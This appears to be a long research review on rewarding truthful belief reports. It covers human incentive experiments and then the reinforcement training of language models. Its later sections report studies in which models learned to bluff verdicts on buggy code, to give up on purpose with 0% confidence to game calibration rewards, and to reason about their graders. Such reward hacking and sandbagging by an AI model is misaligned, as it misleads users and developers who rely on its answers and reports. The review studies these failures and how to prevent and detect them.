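In the dice and urn experiments, participants could read or calculate the true odds. Most beliefs can't be settled that way, and payment has worked better when people had to think about something uncertain.

Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, studied a game in which players decide how much money to contribute to a common project. Players' beliefs about others' contributions were significantly more accurate when the players were paid for accuracy. But they also tended to contribute more than when they made unpaid predictions or none, so the payment changed the behaviour being predicted as well as the predictions.

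Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, asked 1,000 US residents to predict inflation over the next year. Half knew they could earn a bonus of up to $10 for accuracy, which halved with each percentage point of error. The other half earned nothing for the accuracy of this forecast. The researchers set the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same in total, so the study tested the effect of tying pay to accuracy rather than the effect of paying more.

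The average forecast was 6.1% without the bonus and 2.7% with it. Professional forecasters expected 2.1% at the time. The bonus also lowered the standard deviation of the forecasts from 24 percentage points to 17. The two groups still differed when Drobot and colleagues capped the highest and lowest quarters of the forecasts, so the difference was not just due to a few absurd answers.

People who could earn the bonus seem to have tried harder. They spent one to two minutes longer on the survey than the flat-fee group, who took about nine and a half minutes. They also gave round numbers less often (77%, compared with 91% of the flat-fee group). In a second survey, people offered a bonus reported only slightly more searching for information, so looking up the answer probably explains a small part of the difference. Their forecasts also matched their spending plans more closely, which suggests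 the forecasts were closer to the beliefs they actually used.

These results have two limitations as evidence of honesty. First, Drobot and colleagues compared the forecasts with those of professionals, because inflation for the year wasn't yet known. Second, the bonus depended on an official statistic, so someone who thinks official figures understate inflation could earn more by predicting the official figure than by stating the price rises they expected. Their forecast would become more accurate by the official measure without the researchers learning more about what they believed.

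Drobot and colleagues argue that the distortions found by Armantier and Treich are less of a concern in their survey because people can base an inflation forecast on news and experience, and respondents had no way to hedge. The benefit of paying for accuracy may not extend to other economic forecasts. They cite earlier studies in which payment had no significant effect on people's expectations about recessions or unemployment.

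*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) varied the size of the payment, as Armantier and Treich did, but got a very different result. The researchers worked with a payments company and asked the owners or chief executives of 6,594 American firms to predict their sales through that company over the next quarter. A forecast within 10% of actual sales earned a bonus. In three of the ten survey rounds, the researchers randomly assigned bonuses of $0 to $400.

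Forecasts were 16% too optimistic on average, and only 18% of them were within 10% of actual sales. The largest bonus reduced the average optimism by about three quarters, but each extra $100 raised the share of successful forecasts by only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the error varied from firm to firm, so reducing the average optimism made individual forecasts little more accurate. The improvement didn't last into later rounds.

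In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers prompted some firms to look at a dashboard of their own recent sales. This raised the success rate by about 2 points, as much as an extra $220 of bonus would have. According to an earlier summary by Bloom and colleagues, better use of data mainly reduced noise, while higher bonuses mainly reduced optimism.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that some owners keep their forecasts high to motivate themselves, their employees or their investors, and can lower them when accuracy pays enough. If so, the bonus made them more honest as well as more accurate. But Healy questions what a bonus for landing within 10% elicits. To win it, an owner should name the figure most likely to be close to actual sales, which isn't necessarily the average they expect. If a firm usually has modest sales and occasionally has an excellent quarter, that figure is lower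 than the expected average. Part of the apparent fall in optimism could come from owners choosing forecasts to win the bonus.

### Comparisons that find little difference

Researchers who compare complicated payment rules with no payment for accuracy often find that neither works clearly better. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared unpaid reports with the binarized rule and a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In this mechanism, a person states the probability of an event, and a computer then draws a probability at random. If the computer's number is higher, the person gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning a prize. If it is lower, they win the prize if the event happens. A person who states the true probability always gets the better of the two bets.

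Neither the binarized rule nor the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, both paid methods, improved average accuracy, according to a summary in 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* Both took more time, and participants found them harder. Both also led to larger errors than unpaid reports, and the errors were more systematic under the binarized rule. People who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, but not under the binarized rule.

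Unlike the study by Danz and colleagues, this comparison includes people who earned nothing for accuracy. It provides some independent evidence that the binarized rule distorts reports, but it can't show how a simpler payment would have affected them.

A 2021 review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha argues that simple payments can work better than complex scoring rules, even if truth-telling isn't always the best strategy under the simple payments. Complex rules are riskiest for people who struggle with numbers or have little attention to spare. Drobot and colleagues cite the review's argument as their reason for choosing a simple bonus.

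Healy's overview of the literature also reports mixed results. Of two studies that compared the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with no payment, one found no difference and the other found that payment worked better. Healy lists a 2015 study by Trautmann and van de Kuilen as evidence both for and against payment. Payment reduced the noise in people's reports, but unpaid people more often gave an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to 100%.

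### Why the results differ

Payment can improve a report only if the person has room to do better. In the urn task, participants needed only to repeat a number, so the details of the payment rule could do little except tempt them to report a different one. But someone asked about inflation or next quarter's sales can make more effort, by thinking longer, remembering more or resisting a first guess.

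But payment doesn't always help when a question is difficult. Danz and colleagues also asked for harder estimates, which participants had to revise after seeing one and then another ball from the selected urn. Among people with full details, a third of these revised estimates were more than 15 points from the correct answer, compared with roughly a quarter in most other groups. When the correct answer was neither near certainty nor near 50%, people with full details said exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for people without figures.

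People also need the skill to turn effort into a better answer. Healy summarizes a 2022 experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening, in which payment reduced errors among people who understood the basics of updating probabilities. Among people who didn't, payment made no difference when they had to update, and it made their reports worse when the new information was worthless and they should have left their estimate alone.

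Complex payment rules seem to do more harm than simple ones, but the evidence doesn't separate complexity from effort very well. The inflation and sales studies used payments that anyone can understand, such as a bonus for getting close, but they also asked about beliefs that take effort to form. Armantier and Treich used a table with 149 rows, and the binarized rule requires people to weigh two chances against each other. The studies with these complex payments mostly asked about odds that participants could read or calculate.

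Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less detail when researchers don't need an exact probability. A participant could name the most likely outcome and earn a prize if it occurs, or say only whether the probability exceeds 30%. A false answer then reduces the participant's expected earnings more, and the participant has less room to hedge.

The participants in the urn task responded to the details of the scoring rule. A language model can do the same only if it has read about those details, for instance in a prompt.

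The inflation study and the addition experiment both found a narrower gap between men's and women's answers, but the researchers interpret it in opposite ways. Women usually forecast higher inflation than men do. In the inflation study, by Drobot and colleagues, this gap was about 7 percentage points in the flat-fee group after adjusting for other characteristics. In the two groups with a bonus for this forecast, it was 3.9 and 2.8 points and no longer statistically significant. Drobot and colleagues regard the narrower gap as a sign of better data. In the addition experiment, Danz and colleagues found that the gap between men's and women's confidence narrowed when participants knew the payment rule, and they regard this as a distortion.

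Both interpretations may be right, but neither experiment observed people's true beliefs. A narrower spread of answers can mean that people thought harder or that they chose a safe middle value. Researchers can distinguish these explanations in experiments with known odds, but those are also the experiments in which payment can improve answers the least.

A payment can reduce the bias in people's reports but make them noisier, or do the opposite. The average squared error of a set of reports is their squared bias plus their variance, so a noisier method can still come closer to the truth if it is less biased.

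A rough calculation from Armantier and Treich's estimates shows that, for an 80% event, a single report typically misses the truth by about 12 percentage points with ordinary pay, 13 with hypothetical pay and 22 with tenfold pay. Ordinary and hypothetical pay therefore work about equally well for getting one person's estimate. Averaging the reports of 100 people removes most of the random error but leaves the shared bias, so the average misses by about 6 points with ordinary pay, 2.5 with hypothetical pay and 19 with tenfold pay.

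Armantier and Treich therefore suggest that researchers who can tolerate more noise in return for less bias may be better off using hypothetical payments. This advice suits beliefs that people report almost correctly without payment, but not those of the business owners. They were already biased without a bonus, and the bonus reduced that bias while leaving most of the other errors in place.

The distinction between bias and random error also matters for a language model's stated confidence. A calibration test over thousands of answers mainly reveals bias, because much of the random error averages out. Both kinds of error can affect a user who relies on the model's stated confidence in a single answer.

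## Can payment weaken an existing motive to be honest?

Paying people for something they already do willingly sometimes makes them do less of it, an effect called crowding out. If this applied to honesty, a reward for truthful reports could weaken the motive it was meant to support. Payment has crowded out effort in some experiments but not in others. People's honesty seems fairly robust, since most people pass up much of what they could gain by lying, and rewarding truthful answers in a survey about misconduct led to more admissions. No experiment found so far isolates crowding out in a language model.

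### Why payment might backfire

Payment can change why people think they do something. According to self-perception theory, people infer their own motives partly from their circumstances, as an outside observer would. Someone who earns money for solving puzzles may conclude that they do it for the money, and lose interest when the money stops.

An offer of payment can also signal distrust, because it suggests that people wouldn't do the right thing without it. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) summarizes the theory that rewards weaken people's own motivation when they seem controlling and strengthen it when they seem supportive.

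Finally, a price can replace a social norm. When some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Uno and Takahashi note in a Japanese review of this research that ending the fine didn't restore the original motivation.

Paying for honesty could weaken an existing motive to be honest. A witness who earns money for each true statement may start to see telling the truth as a paid service. Healy lists a related argument against paying people to report their beliefs: a complex payment rule can crowd out the motive to report truthfully if small lies barely reduce the payment.

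### Small payments and effort

The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), with detailed results in their 1998 working paper. In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for taking part. One group earned nothing more, while the other three earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer (about 3, 29 and 86 cents).

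| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

In the second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door to collect money for charity. All heard a talk about the importance of the cause, and some pairs could also keep a sum equal to 1% or 10% of what they collected.

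| Payment offered | Average collected, in shekels | Pairs that collected nothing (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 |
| 1% | 154 | 9 |
| 10% | 219 | 2 |

In both experiments, people did worse with a small payment than with none, but the evidence for this drop is fairly weak, with p-values of 0.09 for the test and 0.10 for the donations. By comparison, the p-value for the rise in test scores between 0.1 shekels and 1 shekel is 0.0004. Much of the drop in test scores came from students who barely tried. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the average was 33.1 without payment and 30.7 with the smallest payment, and the difference was no longer significant. The small payment seems to have affected keen collectors too, since the ten most successful pairs collected an average of 316 shekels with the 1% offer and 439 without it.

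Gneezy and Rustichini think that merely mentioning money changed how participants saw the situation. In their view, participants who were offered no money worked because they had agreed to help, while those offered 0.1 shekels compared the money with the effort and decided it wasn't worth much effort. Other people didn't foresee this effect. In a group of 53 students who earned more when a test taker did well, 46 chose to pay the test taker the 0.1 shekels at their own expense.

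### How general is the effect?

Psychologists usually measure crowding out after the payment has ended. In a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, which Gneezy and Rustichini describe, students played with a puzzle in three sessions. One group earned money for solving it, but only in the second session. In the third session, these students spent less free time on the puzzle than students who had never been paid.

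*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) pooled 128 studies and found that people rewarded for doing, finishing or doing well at a task later chose it less often, with modest effects of 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Their own ratings of interest fell by less. Praise increased both measures by about a third of a standard deviation.

While a payment is on offer, though, even a tiny one can raise effort. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) reported an experiment in which 9,861 online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Everyone earned a flat dollar. An additional tenth of a cent per 100 points raised effort by 24%, and an additional cent per 100 points raised it by 33%. The 208 academic experts who predicted the results had on average expected the smaller payment to reduce effort by 12%.

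Key pressing is dull, however, so people may have had little existing motivation for payment to weaken. Crowding out has replicated better in charitable work. In *Comparing the Effects of Non-Monetary Incentives and Monetary Incentives on Prosocial Behavior*, Munichor and Heller (2023) revisited the donation experiment and again found that students who could earn a little money collected less than students who earned none. In 2024, Holzmeister and colleagues replicated another crowding-out result, from Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017).

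Larger payments can still crowd out existing motives. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* compared the same workers under different conditions and found this effect even with strong incentives, though a minority said the pay made them more motivated. Strong incentives usually raise output, which can hide a loss of other motives. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don’t pay the highly motivated too much*, found that high pay mainly crowded out motivation among people who were highly motivated to begin with.

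Omidmand and Nosratabadi pooled studies of contributors to open-source software and similar projects and found no sign of crowding out. Contributors who earned or valued money tended to enjoy the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). But companies may hire volunteers who already like the work, so the correlation doesn't show whether being paid changes how much a person enjoys it.

*Incentives for prosocial activities*, an overview from IZA World of Labor, concludes that early studies often found payment crowding out existing motivation, while later work shows that incentives often succeed. Crowding out seems most likely when people already care about the activity and the payment is too small to make up for the motivation it displaces. Honest reporting could fit that description, but these experiments measured effort, and people can try less hard without lying.

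### When lying pays

Experiments on lying show how strongly people are already motivated to be honest. In a 2005 experiment by Gneezy, one player knew which of two options paid the other player more and sent them a message about it. The sender earned more if the other player chose the worse option. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the other player $1, 36% of senders lied. Raising the other player's loss to $10 reduced this to 17%, and raising the sender's gain to $10 as well increased it to 52%.

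Gneezy and Kajackaite (2020), in *Externalities, stakes, and lying*, found that participants lied less when a lie cost another person money, but this difference disappeared when the stakes were five times as high.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's 2013 study had no other player. People rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could prove that any one person had lied, but a group reporting more high-paying numbers than chance would predict showed that some people had. Tripling the payment made little difference to the reports.

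Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They converted the reports to a scale on which 0 is the average for an honest group and 1 means everyone claims the highest payment. The average was 0.23, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest payment were a dollar, an honest group would earn 50 cents on average, and these participants would earn about 62.

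The potential gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but its size had little effect on the average report. Each extra dollar changed the average by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and +0.003 in comparisons within studies.

The $50 payments come from a 2017 study by Kajackaite and Gneezy, who explain why larger gains may have so little effect. In one version of their experiment, participants reported a die roll. In another, they first thought of a number and then reported whether the roll matched it, so no one else could find out whether they had lied. Larger payments increased lying only in the second version. This suggests that fear of exposure keeps some people from lying for more money.

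New experiments by Abeler and colleagues support this explanation. Participants lied less when the researchers could see the true outcome on a computer. The results fit only models in which people want both to be honest and to appear honest. Payment might weaken the wish to appear honest more easily than the wish to be honest, since a true statement is weaker evidence of someone's character if they earn money for making it.

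Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig's *The Truth About Lies* pooled 565 experiments and also found that larger payments increase lying in games with another player, but not in die-roll and coin-flip tasks. Such averages need some caution. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that even the coin-flip studies in that analysis differ too much to combine. Research on dishonesty has also had several retractions and allegations of data fraud.

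These experiments show that larger gains from lying don't simply override people's honesty. But because none of them paid anyone to tell the truth, they can't show whether such payment would strengthen or weaken honesty.

### Paying for admissions

Three researchers came closer to testing this in a survey published in 2012. They asked American academic psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, such as leaving out studies that didn't work. Of the 5,964 people they contacted, 2,155 responded anonymously. The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity, and they told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful the answers were.

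They judged truthfulness with the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require anyone to know the true answer. Each person answers a question and also estimates what percentage of others will say yes. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In simplified form, the score is the natural logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. If 40% say yes and people predicted 30% on average, a yes scores ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29 and a no scores ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15.

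The method relies on people's tendency to see their own behaviour as common. A psychologist who has dropped inconvenient data usually gives a higher estimate of how many colleagues have done so than one who hasn't. She therefore expects the others to underestimate the number, so answering yes is better for her. The same reasoning makes no the better answer for someone who has never done it. In theory, honesty earns the highest expected score if everyone else is honest and some further assumptions hold.

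| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Excluding data after checking how that affects the results | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
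| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The average admission rate for the nine practices other than falsification rose from 33.0% to 36.6%. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the increases for early stopping and unexpected findings were statistically significant. The incentive tended to raise admissions more for practices that psychologists considered harder to defend, where false denials are more likely.

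These results are evidence against strong crowding out, but they don't rule it out. The researchers had no record of what people had actually done, so they assumed that more admissions meant more honesty. The group with the incentive was also explicitly asked to tell the truth, which may have had its own effect. The money went to charity, which may support a person's wish to do the right thing, while a cash payment could make the answer feel like a transaction. The survey tested only one incentive, so it can't show whether a larger one would have worked better.

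The psychologists received a link to the article that described the scoring formula, but not the details. That may have helped, since Danz and colleagues found that people gave more false reports when they knew how a payment rule worked.

### What would count as crowding out in a model?

Psychologists say people have their own motive for an activity if they do it without external reward. By the same test, a model has an honest default if it reports truthfully before anyone rewards it for those particular reports. The default should hold across tasks and wordings, including when a false answer would please the user. It probably comes from earlier training, some of which used rewards, but a person's honesty also comes partly from praise and punishment in childhood.

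Crowding out would be clear only if true reports always earned more than false ones and the model still became less honest than a copy that received no reward for its reports. If false reports earn more, a model that becomes less honest during training is just learning to give the reports that are rewarded most.

The human explanations also don't carry over easily to models, because self-perception, distrust and prices all require someone to notice an offer. A model could notice one if its prompt described the reward, or if it had learned to reason about its graders, as the late o3 checkpoint studied by Højmark and colleagues apparently had. Training might also replace a general habit of honesty with a habit of being honest only when a grader seems to be present. As in Deci's finding, the loss would appear once the reward was gone.

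### Rewarding honest verdicts

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models that were mostly honest at the start and observed when reward training destroyed that honesty. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a short program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns r points if the input works. If it says "correct", it earns b points without any check, even when the program is buggy.

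If a working input earns a reward of r and the model finds one with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should favour honesty when pr is larger than b, the reward for bluffing. One of the models had a success rate of 0.735, so a working input had to earn at least 1.36 times as much as the bluff for training to favour honesty.

The rule worked well across two coding models, several versions of a logic task and a set of maths problems. Honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1. When the ratio was well below 1, models that started almost completely honest on the logic task ended with at most 3% honest verdicts. A probe fitted before this training could still tell the two kinds of logic problem apart in ten of the collapsed models, so they had not lost the information they misreported. The collapse wasn't crowding out, because bluffing earned more reward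 than honesty.

Runs with a reward ratio slightly above 1 look more like reward weakening an existing motive, but other problems in the training set caused the drop in honesty. The verdict used for bluffing is the right answer on those problems, and learning to give it there made the model give it everywhere. On the logic task, honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, although honesty already earned more reward, and then recovered to between 94% and 98%. A coding model trained at a ratio of 1.25 still caught only 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. When Bottman and Oblomkov left the correct programs out of training, it caught 92% but also learned to call every correct program buggy.

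A very large reward for the honest verdict also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models caught 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but the share of correct programs they called correct fell from 80% to 45% and from 74% to 52%. At a ratio of 2, these shares hardly changed. The extra reward for reporting a fault led the models to report faults that weren't there, and a large reward for confessions could likewise lead to false confessions.

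The maths task is the closest to a self-report, because the model could say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer carried a penalty. About 70% of the model's answers were right, so answering lost points on average once the penalty exceeded about 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was 3, but when it was 9, the model learned to say "I don't know" to problems it could often solve. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also varied the reward for abstaining relative to answering, and kept the other training settings the same.

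Bottman and Oblomkov also rewarded some models at random. These rewards had the same average at the start, but they didn't depend on whether the honest verdict came with valid evidence. In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, all nine randomly rewarded models became dishonest. Five of the nine models with checked rewards also became less honest at first, but those five recovered and were mostly honest by the end. Training against the checker had made their attempts succeed more often, so honesty began to earn more reward than bluffing. In the human studies, by contrast, rewards tied to performance tended to weaken people's interest.

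The nearest parallel to Deci's experiment is a schedule that starts with a generous reward and then cuts it. On the harder logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with points only for answers backed by valid evidence, then switched to a reward that also gave points for bluffs. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Models trained with the second reward from the start fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. Starting with the generous reward therefore helped the model stay honest after the cut. But the reward never stopped, and after the first phase the model was good enough at the task that honesty still earned more than bluffing.

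The experiment doesn't isolate crowding out, because no copy of the model continued training without a reward for its verdicts. A direct test would start with a model that reports honestly without a reward. Researchers would train several copies on the same tasks, with no reward, a small reward or a large reward for true reports, and would never reward a false report more than a true one. They would then compare the copies' honesty on new, unscored tasks. If the rewarded copies were less honest than the unrewarded one, the reward would have weakened the model's existing tendency to report honestly.

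## What happens when the model can influence the event it is scored on?

A model that states its confidence in an answer also chooses the answer. It can therefore get a perfect confidence score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0%. If the confidence reward is a Brier score and counts no more than the reward for correctness, an honest best attempt always earns the most. If it counts more, failing on purpose earns more on hard questions, and some models have learned to do this in training.

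### When a wrong answer earns more

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the model loses k times the Brier score. If its best answer has a probability p of being right and it honestly states p, the Brier score averages p(1 − p), as derived earlier. The attempt is therefore worth

p − kp(1 − p).

The model could instead write an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence. It would get no reward for the answer and no penalty for the confidence, for a total of 0. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, so the deliberate error scores higher.

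The table shows what an honest attempt is worth at different weights. Wherever the value is negative, a deliberate error earns more.

| Chance of being right | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.26 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

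When the weight k is above 1, an honest attempt scores higher than a deliberate error only if p is above 1 − 1/k. That threshold is 50% for k = 2, 75% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 10.

If the weight k is too large, a model can lower its average reward by improving its chance of success, p. The value of an attempt changes at a rate of 1 − k + 2kp as p rises, so it increases over the whole range of p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, the value falls until p reaches 25%. For example, if a model improves its chances from 10% to 20%, its average reward drops from −0.08 to −0.12.

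Only the ratio between the two rewards matters here. If a developer multiplies both by ten, every number in the table grows tenfold and the thresholds stay the same.

### Which rewards are safe

Damani and colleagues anticipated this problem when they proposed the reward with k = 1. They proved a condition for any proper scoring rule: the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the most that being right, rather than wrong, can lower the confidence score. Under the Brier score, the largest drop occurs at a stated confidence of 0%, where a right answer loses 1 point and a wrong one loses nothing, so a 1-point reward for correctness is just enough. Under the logarithmic score, the drop has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough.

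Tan and colleagues extended this to schemes in which the reward for a right answer can depend on the stated confidence in any way. An answer given with confidence c earns f(c) if it is right and g(c) if it is wrong, and the scheme must meet three conditions. Interpretability means f rises with confidence and g falls, so a confident right answer earns more than a hesitant one, and a confident wrong answer earns less. Proper scoring means stating the true probability of being right gives the highest expected reward. Best effort means a model that reports honestly earns more on average when its answers are more likely to be right.

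The first condition follows from the second, and the third holds as long as f(c) is larger than g(c). If the model becomes slightly more likely to be right, it receives f(c) slightly more often and g(c) slightly less often, so effort raises its expected reward when f(c) is larger. Adjusting the stated confidence to match makes almost no difference, because the report was already the best one. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, the gap between them is smallest at 0% confidence, where the Brier scheme gives f = 1 − k and g = 0, so k can't exceed 1.

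Tan and colleagues also show that every safe scheme is equivalent to a set of quizzes. In each quiz, a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above t. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers every quiz with a threshold below 70% and declines the rest. Weighting each quiz in proportion to 1 − t produces exactly the Brier scheme with k = 1. A deliberate error can't earn anything in these quizzes, because wrong answers never earn points and declining earns 0.

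### What models learned to do

Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training three small models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion) and Gemma 4 E2B. They left out dividing by the group's spread, a step that causes overconfidence. They trained Qwen 2.5 on all four of their question sets, with 500 updates on each, and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100.

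Two of the datasets, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, contain maths problems. In HotpotQA, the model answers each question using ten passages, two of which hold the relevant facts. HotpotQA-Modified removes two passages from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium ones lose one, and hard ones lose both, so the model has to rely on what it already knows.

The table shows the share of questions Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training with different rewards. The reward in the logarithmic column gives equal weight to the logarithmic score and correctness, and the reward in the last column does not include correctness.

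| Questions | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
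| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on confidence affected accuracy very differently across datasets. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which suggests that it failed questions selectively. On DeepMath, it stopped giving right answers, and by the end of training it sometimes wrote "Unknown" and stated 0% confidence. Accuracy barely changed on BigMath and the ordinary HotpotQA.

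The theory predicts damage wherever the chance of being right is below 50%, so it doesn't explain why the hard BigMath questions showed no damage or why the model gave up on the easier half of DeepMath. One possible explanation is that the model could barely tell its good maths answers from its bad ones, so it would have to choose between always trying and always failing. With correctness as the only reward, it got about two thirds of BigMath right, and at that rate trying earns more reward than failing, even with k = 2. On DeepMath it got about 45% right, and trying earns less. In HotpotQA-Modified the model can see whether the relevant passages are there, so it can give up only on the questions where they are missing.

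The logarithmic results fit the same pattern. Under that score, an honest attempt does better than giving up only when the model has more than a 65% chance of being right, and accuracy held up best on the two question sets where the average chance was above that. But this explanation was formed after seeing the results, and it rests on four question sets and one model. Accuracy also doesn't reveal every case of giving up, because a model loses almost no right answers by giving up on questions it would nearly always get wrong.

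The logarithmic score can be made safe by keeping its weight small. Tan and colleagues set the weight to about 0.19, just low enough that a deliberate error would not increase the reward even at the lowest confidence the program could record, about half a percent. Accuracy on every set then stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

Damani and colleagues had already produced the same collapse in a toy task. Their model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the Brier score and k = 1, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and was well calibrated. With the logarithmic score, it answered −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Under that reward, an honest guess with a 34% chance of being right receives about −0.30 on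 average, so answering −1 with 0% confidence scored better.

They found no such collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on their own version of HotpotQA with missing passages. Its accuracy was 59.5% when trained with the logarithmic score and 63.0% when rewarded for correctness alone. They measured this on questions that kept both relevant passages, so they could have missed a model that gave up only when passages were missing. Even so, the smaller model in the later study fell to 20.2% on the same kind of question. The two studies used different model sizes and training settings, and neither shows which difference mattered.

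### Accurate confidence, dishonest effort

In the most extreme case, Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. It soon wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. None of these answers were correct, so its confidence matched its accuracy and its calibration was perfect.

Every confidence report from this model is accurate, and probably honest too, since the model has every reason to expect an empty answer to be wrong. The distortion is in the answers, because a user who expects the model's best attempt instead gets a deliberate failure with an accurate confidence report. A developer who looks only at calibration would conclude that the training had worked perfectly.

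Developers can detect whether a model is deliberately failing questions by comparing its accuracy with that of a copy trained only for correctness, preferably at each level of difficulty. Tracking overall accuracy isn't enough to detect this. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could rise during training because the model gets better at some questions, even while it deliberately fails others.

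Sometimes a developer wants the model to give up, for example when a wrong medical answer would be worse than none. Tan and colleagues describe how to do this by changing each of the two rewards in a safe scheme by a fixed amount, so that effort is rewarded only above a chosen threshold, t. With the Brier score, this lowers the reward for a right answer and raises the reward for a wrong one. The developer should set t to half the probability above which the model should try to answer. An honest attempt with a probability p of being right gets (p − t)² on average, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence gets t², so the attempt gets a higher reward only when p is above 2t. For example, a developer who wants the model to answer whenever it is at least 50% sure should set t to 25%.

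### Does the safe weight cost accuracy?

With k = 1, models gain nothing by failing on purpose, and in most experiments their accuracy stayed close to that of models trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues found differences of less than one percentage point on HotpotQA for three models, and 0.2 points on maths problems.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report a larger loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and programming, and adding the Brier term lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, from 40.0% to 32.8%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a loss of about two problems. Their other results show which tests had losses. The table orders the tests by the correctness-only model's accuracy.

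| Test | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 27.8% | 24.8% |

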